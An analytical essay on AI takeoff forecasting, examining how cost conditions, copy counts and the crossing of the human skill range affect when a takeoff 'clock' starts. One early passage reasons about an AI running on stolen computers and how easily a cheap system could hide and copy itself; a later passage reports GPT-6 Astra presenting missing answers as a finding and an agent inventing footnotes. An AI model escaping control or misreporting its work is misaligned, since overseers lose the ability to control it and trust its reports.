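AI that can do nearly all of AI research won't speed that research up much if it costs too much to run, so a starting point also needs a cost condition. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) distinguishes two uses of "human-level AI". In one, the AI only has to reproduce what a human can do, at any cost and speed, so a system that costs ten billion dollars a year to run could qualify. In the other, it must also be as cheap as a human and usable in the same situations.

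Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, wrote that AI that matches people at any cost could plausibly arrive years before AI that does so at the cost of a human, and should arguably be much less exciting economically. Yet people often picture the two arriving together. Grace blamed much of this confusion on the lack of separate names, and left the choice of new terms to readers.

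For a takeoff, the time between the two events is the amount by which the interval shrinks when a forecaster adds the cost condition.

### What one expensive system can do

One reason to start the clock when an AI first matches humans, whatever the cost, is that a single system would prove that human-level AI is possible. Rival companies would invest heavily, and governments might act on the news long before the AI was cheap enough to replace any workers. AI Impacts therefore considers this baseline the relevant one for predicting how people will respond. It is also the relevant one for some dangers, because an AI that runs on stolen computers doesn't have to earn back its costs.

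The argument about danger is weaker for extremely expensive systems. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A system that cost $10 billion a year would need about a quarter of that capacity, so it could hardly run unnoticed or make many copies of itself. A system that cost $10 million a year, or 100 times a $100,000 salary, would be much easier to hide.

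AI Impacts considers human ability at human cost the relevant standard for replacing workers, speeding up economic growth or speeding up AI research. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and has another $1 billion to spend. If an equally good AI researcher costs 100 times as much as a person, the company can add ten, which makes discovery about half a percent faster in Cotra's square-root model. If the AI researcher costs a hundredth as much as a person, the company can add 100,000, and discovery becomes about ten times as fast, provided the AIs leave enough computing power for experiments.

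An expensive AI could still change research if it had an idea worth billions, but to come up with one it would need to be much better than the people it was supposed to match. This possibility is therefore a poor reason to start the clock at human level.

### Costs and copies in the definitions

Forecasters rarely state a cost condition as simply as "any cost" or "human cost". Several of the milestones already discussed include one, and some also require a certain number of copies:

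| Milestone | Conditions on cost and copies |
|---|---|
| LEAP's AGI | Running costs up to five times those of human labour |
| AI that can "readily perform" a task (Davidson) | Organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority |
| AI that can "readily automate" a task (Davidson) | The same, plus enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task |
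| Superhuman coder | 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder, on 5% of its computing power |
| AC | The output of all the company's human coders, on 5% of its computing power |
| SAR, in the December 2025 model | The research taste of the company's best researchers, on 1% of its computing power |
| TED-AI | Any 10% of remote jobs in the United States, on half of the country's AI computing power |

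Davidson's profit condition is slightly stricter than cost parity, because the savings must also pay for reorganising the work. In the report for Open Philanthropy, he defines AGI as AI that can readily *perform* all cognitive tasks, but times takeoff by what AI can readily *automate*, so AGI could exist before there were enough copies to replace everyone. Davidson found that ignoring this difference in his simple model didn't distort the result much, since enough copies would follow soon.

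The two coding milestones are much further apart than their names suggest. AI Futures Project notes that AC has the weaker efficiency requirement. As a rough example, if a company spends $40 billion a year on computing, about Anthropic's current rate, and employs 1,000 coders at $1 million each, the AC definition would let it use $2 billion of computing to replace them. That is $2 million per coder, twice what each is paid.

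Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder has the same $2 billion budget, but it has to supply 30,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best coder, so it does the work of 900,000 people. That comes to about $2,200 per person replaced, roughly 1/450 of what a human costs, whereas an AC can cost more than the people it replaces.

TED-AI's condition is loose too. If doing a tenth of remote jobs takes half the country's AI computing power, using all of it would cover only a fifth. A TED-AI that barely qualified could do almost any remote job in the United States but could replace only a minority of remote workers.

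### How long the wait would be

Let *r* be the AI's cost divided by the human's when the AI first matches the human, and let *f* be the factor by which the price of that ability falls each year. After *t* years the ratio is *r*/*f*ᵗ. The AI reaches cost parity when this equals 1, so the delay in years is

log(*r*) ÷ log(*f*).

| Initial cost, compared with a human | Price falls threefold a year | Tenfold | 13-fold |
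|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the initial cost, a large error in that cost changes the delay relatively little. If prices fall tenfold a year, someone who thinks the first human-level AI will cost 1,000 times as much as a person, when it will cost 100 times as much, overestimates the delay by only a year. At the same rate, LEAP's looser limit of five times human cost would start the clock about eight months before parity.

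If *r* is below 1, the formula gives a negative number, but the delay is zero because AI can't do a task cheaply before it can do the task at all.

The same formula shows how much the definition of a coding milestone can matter. The superhuman coder has to cost 1/900 as much as an AC that only just qualifies, which takes almost three years if costs fall tenfold each year. In practice the gap would probably be shorter, because computing budgets are growing and an AC might well be cheaper than its definition requires.

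### How fast the price of an ability falls

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives a more extreme example. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

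An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. If AI initially cost a hundred times as much as a human, it would take about two years to reach the human's price at the slowest rate and eight months at the fastest. But the analysis compared prices per token (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). Newer models often write far more tokens before answering, so the price of an answer doesn't always fall with the price per token.

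In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues corrected for this by counting the tokens each model used. They found that the price of a given score in science, mathematics or software engineering was falling five- to tenfold a year. They attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition. The threefold column in the table therefore shows roughly what would happen if chips stopped getting cheaper and competition stopped reducing profits.

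These figures come from benchmarks, which may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates a five- to tenfold yearly fall. But it warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle, and that a model below a certain size may never have strong general abilities, however well a company trains it. If so, the price of broad human-level ability could fall more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

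### Why the newest abilities stay expensive

Although the price of any one ability is falling, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Suppose the hardest task that AI can do this year costs $10, and next year a new model does a harder one for $50. The price of the hardest task will have risen fivefold, even if the old task then costs only $1.

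Companies often reach a new ability by building a larger model or letting it reason for longer, and both cost more. Once the ability exists, they can train smaller models to imitate the large one, teach models to reach the answer in fewer steps, and run them on better chips. Scoring 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark took about 43 million tokens in April 2025 but 5 million that December. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, even though the later model had a higher price per token.

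Prices also fall fastest at the start. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily in between, an AI that starts at 100 times the cost of a human reaches human cost in about 16 months, rather than the 22 months it would take at a constant 13-fold fall a year.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. To the extent that this markup explains the early fall in prices, it affects customers more than AI companies, which pay only what their models cost to run. AI could therefore reach cost parity with humans in AI research, where the developer is its own customer, before it does in the rest of the economy.

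Price lists are a poor source of inputs for the formula. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve about every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but hardly fall steadily at all for flagship models. If prices halved every 1.1 years, an AI that initially cost a hundred times as much as a human would take more than seven years to reach the human's price. But this year's economy model can do much more than last year's, so the change in price between them is weak evidence of how quickly a *fixed* ability gets cheaper.

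### What AI costs next to a person

The other input, the initial cost ratio, is harder to measure. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same work for $1 to $10. By that estimate, AI costs between 1% and 20% as much as a human on tasks it can do.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, reached a less comfortable conclusion about harder tasks in December 2025. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ord used a METR chart of spending against time horizon to work out what each model costs per hour of human work replaced:

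| Worker | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | About the same |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | – | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on tasks of an hour and a half |

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that the gap between what AI can do at any price and what it can do affordably will keep growing. He also noted that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of the older o1, so the newer models' true costs might be several times lower.

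Even the worst of Ord's figures implies a short delay. At $350 an hour, o3 costs 2.9 times as much as the engineer. If its price fell 13-fold a year, it would match the engineer's cost in five months. If the buyer also has to pay for the half of attempts that fail, o3 costs 5.8 times as much and the delay would be eight months.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues the opposite, and a more detailed analysis on the same blog compares the costs of AI and people task by task. On tasks near the longest that each model could complete with a 50% success rate, a successful attempt typically cost about 3% of what a person would have been paid. This share did not rise from one generation of models to the next. If spending on each task had been capped at 1/32 of the human price, the length of task that AI could do would still have doubled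 about every three months.

The two results differ mainly because of how Ord calculated the hourly cost. He divided the spending limit a model needs to reach its full horizon by the length of a more typical task. That limit has to be high enough for the most expensive tasks the model completes. The median cost of the one-to-two-hour tasks GPT-5 completed was $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. The task-by-task figure is the better guide to what a company would pay, but it may be too low, because AI may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for it.

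Gundlach and colleagues found some support for Ord's growing gap. On the science questions, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores at any cost, so gains that take the best models one year would take about two years on a fixed budget. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering. But this gap doesn't delay cost parity with humans while both the best models and the fixed-budget ones cost less than people. A scientist paid $60 an hour who spent ten minutes on one of the science questions would cost $10, over 30 times the 30 cents that o3 cost in early 2025.

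### Could more money have started the clock sooner?

A 3% cost ratio doesn't quite settle the matter, because "any cost" strictly includes what AI could do if someone paid much more than anyone has. Perhaps last year's models could have done this year's tasks at a thousand times the price.

On METR's software tasks, the any-cost clock probably starts only months before the human-cost clock. METR keeps spending until a model stops improving, and Ord's curves flatten out for every AI but not for people. He marks the start of the plateau where 10% more spending lengthens the tasks a model can do by only 1%. At that rate, doubling their length would take about 1,000 times the money, and a buyer could get the same improvement by waiting about three months for a better model.

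Higher spending improved results more on some other tasks. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its most expensive version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles and the forerunner of ARC-AGI-3. If a person would solve one for $10, o3 cost 300 times as much, and with prices falling 13-fold a year, it would take 2.2 years to match the human price. Such a result would count for an any-cost clock but not for a human-cost clock.

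The ratio also depends on whose pay it uses. An AI that costs $300 an hour is ten times as expensive as an office worker who earns $30 an hour, so if its cost falls tenfold each year, it will match the worker's pay in a year. The same AI is already cheaper than a researcher who earns $1 million a year, or about $500 an hour. Requiring AI to cost no more than a human therefore tends to delay the ordinary-worker clock more than the top-expert clock, if both workers' tasks take the same amount of computing power.

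Checking the AI's work can cost more than running the AI. Benchmarks are scored automatically, but in most jobs a person has to check the answers, and that person's time doesn't get 13 times cheaper every year. If checking a report takes half as long as writing it, the AI has to cost less than half of what the writer is paid. If checking takes as long as writing, the AI can't reach price parity, however cheap it becomes, until people trust it enough to check less.

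Today's systems therefore suggest little or no delay for work that AI can already do reliably. But they still lack some of the abilities needed to reach a human baseline. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The last of the missing abilities could arrive at a high price, as o3's puzzle-solving did. Even then, I'd guess the delay will be under two years because new abilities get cheaper so quickly, but nobody can measure the price of an ability that doesn't exist yet.

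### When there aren't enough copies

AI can be cheap to run and still too scarce to replace many people. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones. These agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers do now, although delays in building data centres could postpone this.

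Suppose the first human-level AI needs 100 times as much computing power as today's best models. The same hardware could then run between a few hundred thousand and a few million copies. That would be far too few for Davidson's full automation, but more than the 100,000 AI researchers in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example. If today's models cost 3% of what a person does, each copy would cost about three times as much as a person. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, a copy would cost the same as a person in less than six months.

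A shortage of chips can also keep the price up after the running cost has fallen. If an AI costs $3,000 to run on a $100,000 job, its owner can still charge customers close to $100,000 while there are too few chips to meet demand. A clock based on running costs, like LEAP's, would already have started, even though customers would have saved almost nothing.

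## How long AI takes to pass from ordinary to expert performance

The human range is the gap in skill between an ordinary performer and the best performer in a field. Under any cost condition, an ordinary-worker clock starts earlier than a top-expert clock by the time AI takes to cross that range. The choice of clock hardly matters if the crossing takes two months, but it may matter more than anything else forecasters disagree about if the crossing takes thirty years. Legg's estimate of three to six years lies in between, and others have defended estimates near both extremes.

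### From the village idiot to Einstein

The best-known argument that AI would pass quickly from ordinary to expert performance comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. Yudkowsky says people tend to picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because they only deal with other people. He drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end. The two humans are very close together, with the chimpanzee much further away, because human brains have the same parts and Einstein's advantage may come from a few minor genetic differences. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right, at the end Yudkowsky had reserved for minds such as a planet-sized computer.

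The essay is about distances between minds and gives no dates. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes the further inference many people make, that if all human brains have nearly the same design, AI development should pass through the range of human ability very quickly, without spending years at the level of an employable but limited worker.

AI Impacts rejects this reasoning, and the objection seems right, because things with the same design can perform very differently. If two cars are the same model but one is slow because its fuel line leaks, a mechanic can make it as fast as the other in an afternoon. But an engineer inventing the car from scratch, who has only just matched the slow one, may need years to match the fast one. Scott Alexander considers a biological version on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in which people differ partly because harmful mutations have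 damaged some brains more than others.

In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts argues that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it, but doesn't discuss how far intelligence could extend above it. Yudkowsky's drawing could therefore be accurate and AI could still cross the human range slowly, just as a 20-kilometre walk takes about four hours even though it covers a tiny fraction of the distance around the Earth.

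The far end of Yudkowsky's line is also well beyond ASI, which the AI Futures Project puts only two human ranges above the best human.

*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that on many cognitive tasks the median practitioner is closer in skill to a complete beginner than to the best. If so, an AI that has just become good enough to employ still has most of the human range ahead of it.

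### Chess, Go and image recognition

AI Impacts has looked up how long the crossing took in several fields:

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Best player, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| ImageNet image classification | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

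The chess figure, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), uses Elo ratings, on which a beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any human had reached by 2020. AI Impacts didn't use Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player overall. Using it would shorten the crossing to 40 years. The 1957 starting date comes from a diagram with no stated source, but it would have to be wrong by decades to change the conclusion.

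These ratings imply that chess programs gained about 43 points a year while passing through the human range. From 2006 to 2020, they gained about 47 a year. That record does not suggest that programs improve faster within the human range than below or above it.

In Go, the early dates are rough because programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The end date is clearer, since DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. The change seemed sudden to people watching at the time. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) recounts that Go programs improved gradually against amateurs for decades, then went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the world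 champion Lee Sedol within six months.

The ImageNet result is based on very few people's scores at naming what is in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the untrained level at 81% correct, the median score of five people (the researchers and some friends). It sets the trained level at about 95%, the score of one person who had practised on several hundred images. Nobody classifies these images for a living, so a talented person with years of practice might have scored higher, which would have made the crossing longer.

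### Davidson's replies

In the 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson treated the decades that chess, Go and draughts took as part of the strongest case for a slow takeoff. They give some reason to doubt any model in which AI crosses the human range on most economically valuable tasks in under ten years, as Davidson's own model usually does. He suggested several ways to resolve the conflict:

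- Older game programs used methods that improve more slowly than machine learning.
- Investment in them grew more slowly, and AI wasn't helping with the research.
- The range that matters for the economy is the one among people who are paid to do the task, which is much narrower than the range that includes amateurs.

He also accepted that the games might be a fair guide, in which case AI has further to go than his best guess suggests. He called the question very important to investigate.

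Chess ratings give a rough estimate of how much shorter the crossing is when only paid players count. At a steady 43 points a year, programs needed about 32 years to get from the average player's level to the best player's, and about 16 to get there from the professional level. Leaving out amateurs therefore removes two-thirds of the 49 years, but 16 years is still slow. In Go, the same restriction leaves six months if the crossing ends with Lee Sedol's defeat, or about a year and a half if it ends in May 2017.

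AlphaGo learned much of its skill from data and from playing against itself, while the chess programs of the time relied mainly on search and hand-written rules. The contrast supports Davidson's point about methods. But DeepMind also spent far more than earlier Go programmers had, so the contrast doesn't show how much of AlphaGo's progress came from its methods and how much from the spending.

### Forecasting, programming and mathematics

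More recent crossings have been much faster. The best-documented one is in forecasting, which involves giving probabilities for future events. On ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast of a group of ordinary people beat every language model in October 2024. A year later, the public's median forecast ranked 22nd, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI therefore took between nine and 21 months to go from the public's level to that of superforecasters.

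Both of those levels are group medians, which tend to be more accurate than a typical member's forecasts. AI probably passed the typical individual some time before it passed the group, so the crossing would be longer if measured from the individual's level. The superforecasters' level is also an extrapolation from forecasts they made in 2024.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots since 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

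| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The professionals' lead nearly disappeared in about a year, and the last two figures are too small to distinguish from a tie. Before that, the lead had seemed to be growing, so someone extrapolating from the first four seasons would not have predicted the crossing.

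The date when AI reaches expert performance also depends on whether individuals or teams compete. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot. By summer, four of them still did, although the professionals' team and the bots' team were level.

Which group the median is taken from matters just as much. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in a Metaculus tournament with 1,130 human entrants, putting it in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below that group's median. Everyone who beat it was in that smaller group, so the bot may have overtaken many of the others just by answering more questions.

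In programming and mathematics, the clearest recent results compare AI with the best humans. The best human score at the August 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, was 498.27 (Xinhua, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same limits on time and submissions. No AI had previously outscored the best contestant.

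Ginsburg also shows how far one project can move a model through the range. A small model initially scored 130 points on the 2025 problems, then 291 after further training on programming problems. It scored 468, enough for a gold medal, when it could also generate, test and refine many solutions.

AI first reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but five students did better, with full marks. *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from InternetUA, describes how AI systems got full marks a year later, which only seven of the 666 human contestants managed. Even the median contestant is far better at such problems than most adults, so AI went from excellent to joint first in that year.

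These results show that AI can now cross much of the human range in a year or two, but not that this is typical. Any field in which AI has passed both the ordinary and the top level since 2023 must have taken less than four years. The list would not yet include a crossing that began in 2023 and will take fifteen years.

### Measuring the range in standard deviations

Another approach is to estimate how far AI moves through the human range with each OOM of effective compute. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AI gains about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per OOM, with "huge error bars". If ability in a profession follows a bell curve, someone one SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone two SDs above is better than about 98%. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 SDs above the median, so AI would need about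 2.6 OOMs (3.1 ÷ 1.2) to get there from the median.

Greenblatt puts the usual pace of AI progress at about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs, which is close to the 13-fold that Kwa assumed. At that pace, 2.6 OOMs take about 2.2 years. The last column below allows for the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's findings at Anthropic:

| From the median professional to | SDs | OOMs | Years at the usual pace | Years at 1.7 times that pace |
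|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 90th percentile, LEAP's baseline | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The 98th percentile | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| The 99.9th percentile | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| The best of 2 million people | 5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

"Top expert" is too vague a baseline. In a profession of 2 million people, about 2,000 are at or above the 99.9th percentile, and at the usual pace AI takes another 1.4 years to get from that percentile to the level of the very best.

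The figure of 1.2 comes mainly from exams. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT and by 1.9 on a calculus exam, with several other results in between. Greenblatt puts the two models 1 to 1.5 OOMs apart. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 also seem to have improved by about one SD each time on competitive programming and mathematics.

Other evidence suggests that AI would pass from ordinary to expert performance faster. People with bigger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests, and extrapolating from this gives up to 6 SDs per OOM. A version of AlphaGo went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best in 25 hours of training, which suggests about 4 SDs per OOM. At that rate, AI would get from the median to the 99.9th percentile in eight months. But human brains didn't evolve the way companies train models, and comparing two moments in one training run can make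 progress look faster than it is. Greenblatt reasonably gives more weight to the exams.

The SD model may also underestimate how long AI takes to pass through the top of the human range. Greenblatt expects so, based on the history of such crossings. In an alternative model, each OOM improves an AI's rank in its profession 20-fold. Getting from the 99.9th percentile to the best of 2 million then takes 2.2 years at the usual pace, rather than the SD model's 1.4.

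Both versions assume that a company uses only part of each OOM to make its AI more skilled. The rest goes to running three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. A company that cared only about skill could presumably cross the range sooner.

### What the best researchers' taste is worth

Standard deviations measure how rare a skill is, and a rare skill needn't be very valuable. For AI research, the AI Futures Project estimates the value of taste directly, as how many times more a company would learn from its experiments, with the same computers, if all its researchers had the top researcher's taste instead of the median researcher's. In August 2026 Lifland raised the estimate from 3.7 times to 4. Kokotajlo also uses 4, and Halstead uses 4.35.

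A fourfold difference is large enough for AI's improving taste to speed up the crossing. Suppose better algorithms supply half of AI progress and growing computing power supplies the other half. If taste makes algorithms improve four times as fast, overall progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If the pace rises to that level by the same percentage with each step through the human range, the 2.2-year crossing takes about 1.4 years. The 1.7-fold speed-up implies roughly the same time, but the two effects shouldn't be multiplied together, because AI's improving taste may already account for some of the speed-up that METR measured.

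Greenblatt also warns against using calendar time to compare this crossing with the ones in chess or Go, where AI wasn't helping with the research. Suppose AI matches a company's median researcher at the start of 2027 and its best researchers at the start of 2028, while progress runs at three times its usual pace. The crossing lasts one calendar year but covers three years of ordinary progress, and the three years is the figure to use in the comparison.

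### Why AI masters tests before jobs

Tests usually consist of short problems whose answers a computer can check. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar problems, as Ginsburg did, and let it try many solutions before it submits one. But a manager may have to wait months to find out whether a single research plan was good.

The problems in a test also tend to be of similar difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put AI models and benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark is

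1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is larger when the tasks are closer together in difficulty. They found that the best models' capability rises by about 0.55 units a year.

If an ordinary person scores 50% on some benchmark and an expert scores 90%, the formula implies that AI has to gain 2.2/*α* units to get from one score to the other. This takes one year if *α* is 4 and four years if *α* is 1. Most jobs mix easy tasks with very hard ones, so they probably behave more like a benchmark with the lower *α*.

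Forecasting is a small-scale example of this. In May 2026, AI matched superforecasters on questions that depend mostly on looking up data and estimating how often similar events happen. An AI system first ranked above superforecasters about two months later on questions from prediction markets, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

The gap is wider in programming. In the month that an AI system outscored every contestant at the IOI, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had only doubled programmers' speed. A METR study had found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated the speed-up at about four times in April.

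Research taste may follow the same pattern. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on taste problems whose answers researchers can check. Yet in the typical simulation that fits METR's findings, AI's taste across real research had only reached the median researcher's level by September 2026. If that is right, and AI keeps moving through the range of human ability at a pace between its usual one and the recent faster one, it will match the best AI researchers one to three years after it matched the median one. Going from median to expert performance could easily take longer in professions where mistakes take years to discover, because AI developers would have much less to train on.

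## Whether anyone could tell that a baseline had been crossed

If AI does well on tests years before it can do the jobs those tests simulate, a forecaster who uses a test score to date the start of takeoff may place it years too early, an error that could be longer than a fast takeoff itself.

### Two tests of professional work

OpenAI's GDPval compares AI directly with professionals. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote its tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a person's, without knowing which is which. AI reaches parity when these graders rate its work as better than or equal to the person's half the time. An AI that wins 30 comparisons in 100, ties 20 and loses 50 has therefore reached parity, even though it loses more often than it wins.

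Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached parity with industry experts, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. It attributes this gap to benchmark tasks being tidy and self-contained, as they must be for testers to run them quickly and often, while real work is messier. An Epoch AI researcher tried to give AI three of his own tasks, and it failed at all of them. One was copying a finished article from Google Docs into the newsletter software Substack. ChatGPT's agent moved the main text but made up the footnotes.

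The economic effects have since become measurable. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated US companies' exposure to AI agents from how closely their share prices move with weekly use of agents. Each extra standard deviation of exposure predicted 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% over nine. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs. AI catching up with junior staff before senior staff would produce this pattern, but companies may also find junior posts easier to leave unfilled. Either way, a gradual change in hiring doesn't show when AI matched staff at either level.

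Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 complete, paid projects from Upwork freelancers, including animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The AI's score is the share of projects that pass.

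GPT-5.2 scored 2.5%, failing 39 out of 40 projects, although it had reached parity with professionals on the other test. Both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's.

The gap between the scores partly reflects the kind of work in each test as well as how complete that work is. An RLI project can require many files that have to agree with one another, such as an architect's floor plan and a 3D model of the same house. Many projects also involve design, video or 3D software, which AI still operates badly, while GDPval has more of the documents and spreadsheets that AI handles well. The RLI doesn't test whole jobs either, because it leaves out work that involves dealing directly with clients.

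AI has improved quickly on the RLI. The latest scores, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The best score was 2.5% about eight months earlier, so the best AI went from one pass for every 39 failures to about one for every five. If that ratio kept improving at the same rate, AI would pass half the projects in early 2027, more than a year after it reached parity on GDPval, and 90% of them in late 2027. This projection is only an illustration, because some of the improvement came from giving the newer models better tools, bigger budgets and a second AI to criticise their work.

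Dating the crossing also depends on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models its scores were too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. Anyone relying on it would have dated the crossing too early. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are weak at using 3D software.

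The choice of occupations matters too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect the strongest AI to matter most. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but if the clock starts when AI reaches the level of an ordinary worker, the benchmark has to include ordinary industries.

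An employer can avoid some of these problems by testing AI on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee. The paper still counts every task as failed, because a manager would have rejected or revised all of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

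### Whose hours METR counts

METR's time horizon puts people and AI on a single scale. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives the length of task, in human working time, at which leading models succeed half the time:

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

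METR got the hours by timing people it calls baseliners. Most were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with several years' experience but no previous knowledge of the code they worked on. METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. A 12-hour horizon therefore means that an AI has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person new to the code 12 hours, but it doesn't show what percentage of programmers the AI outperforms.

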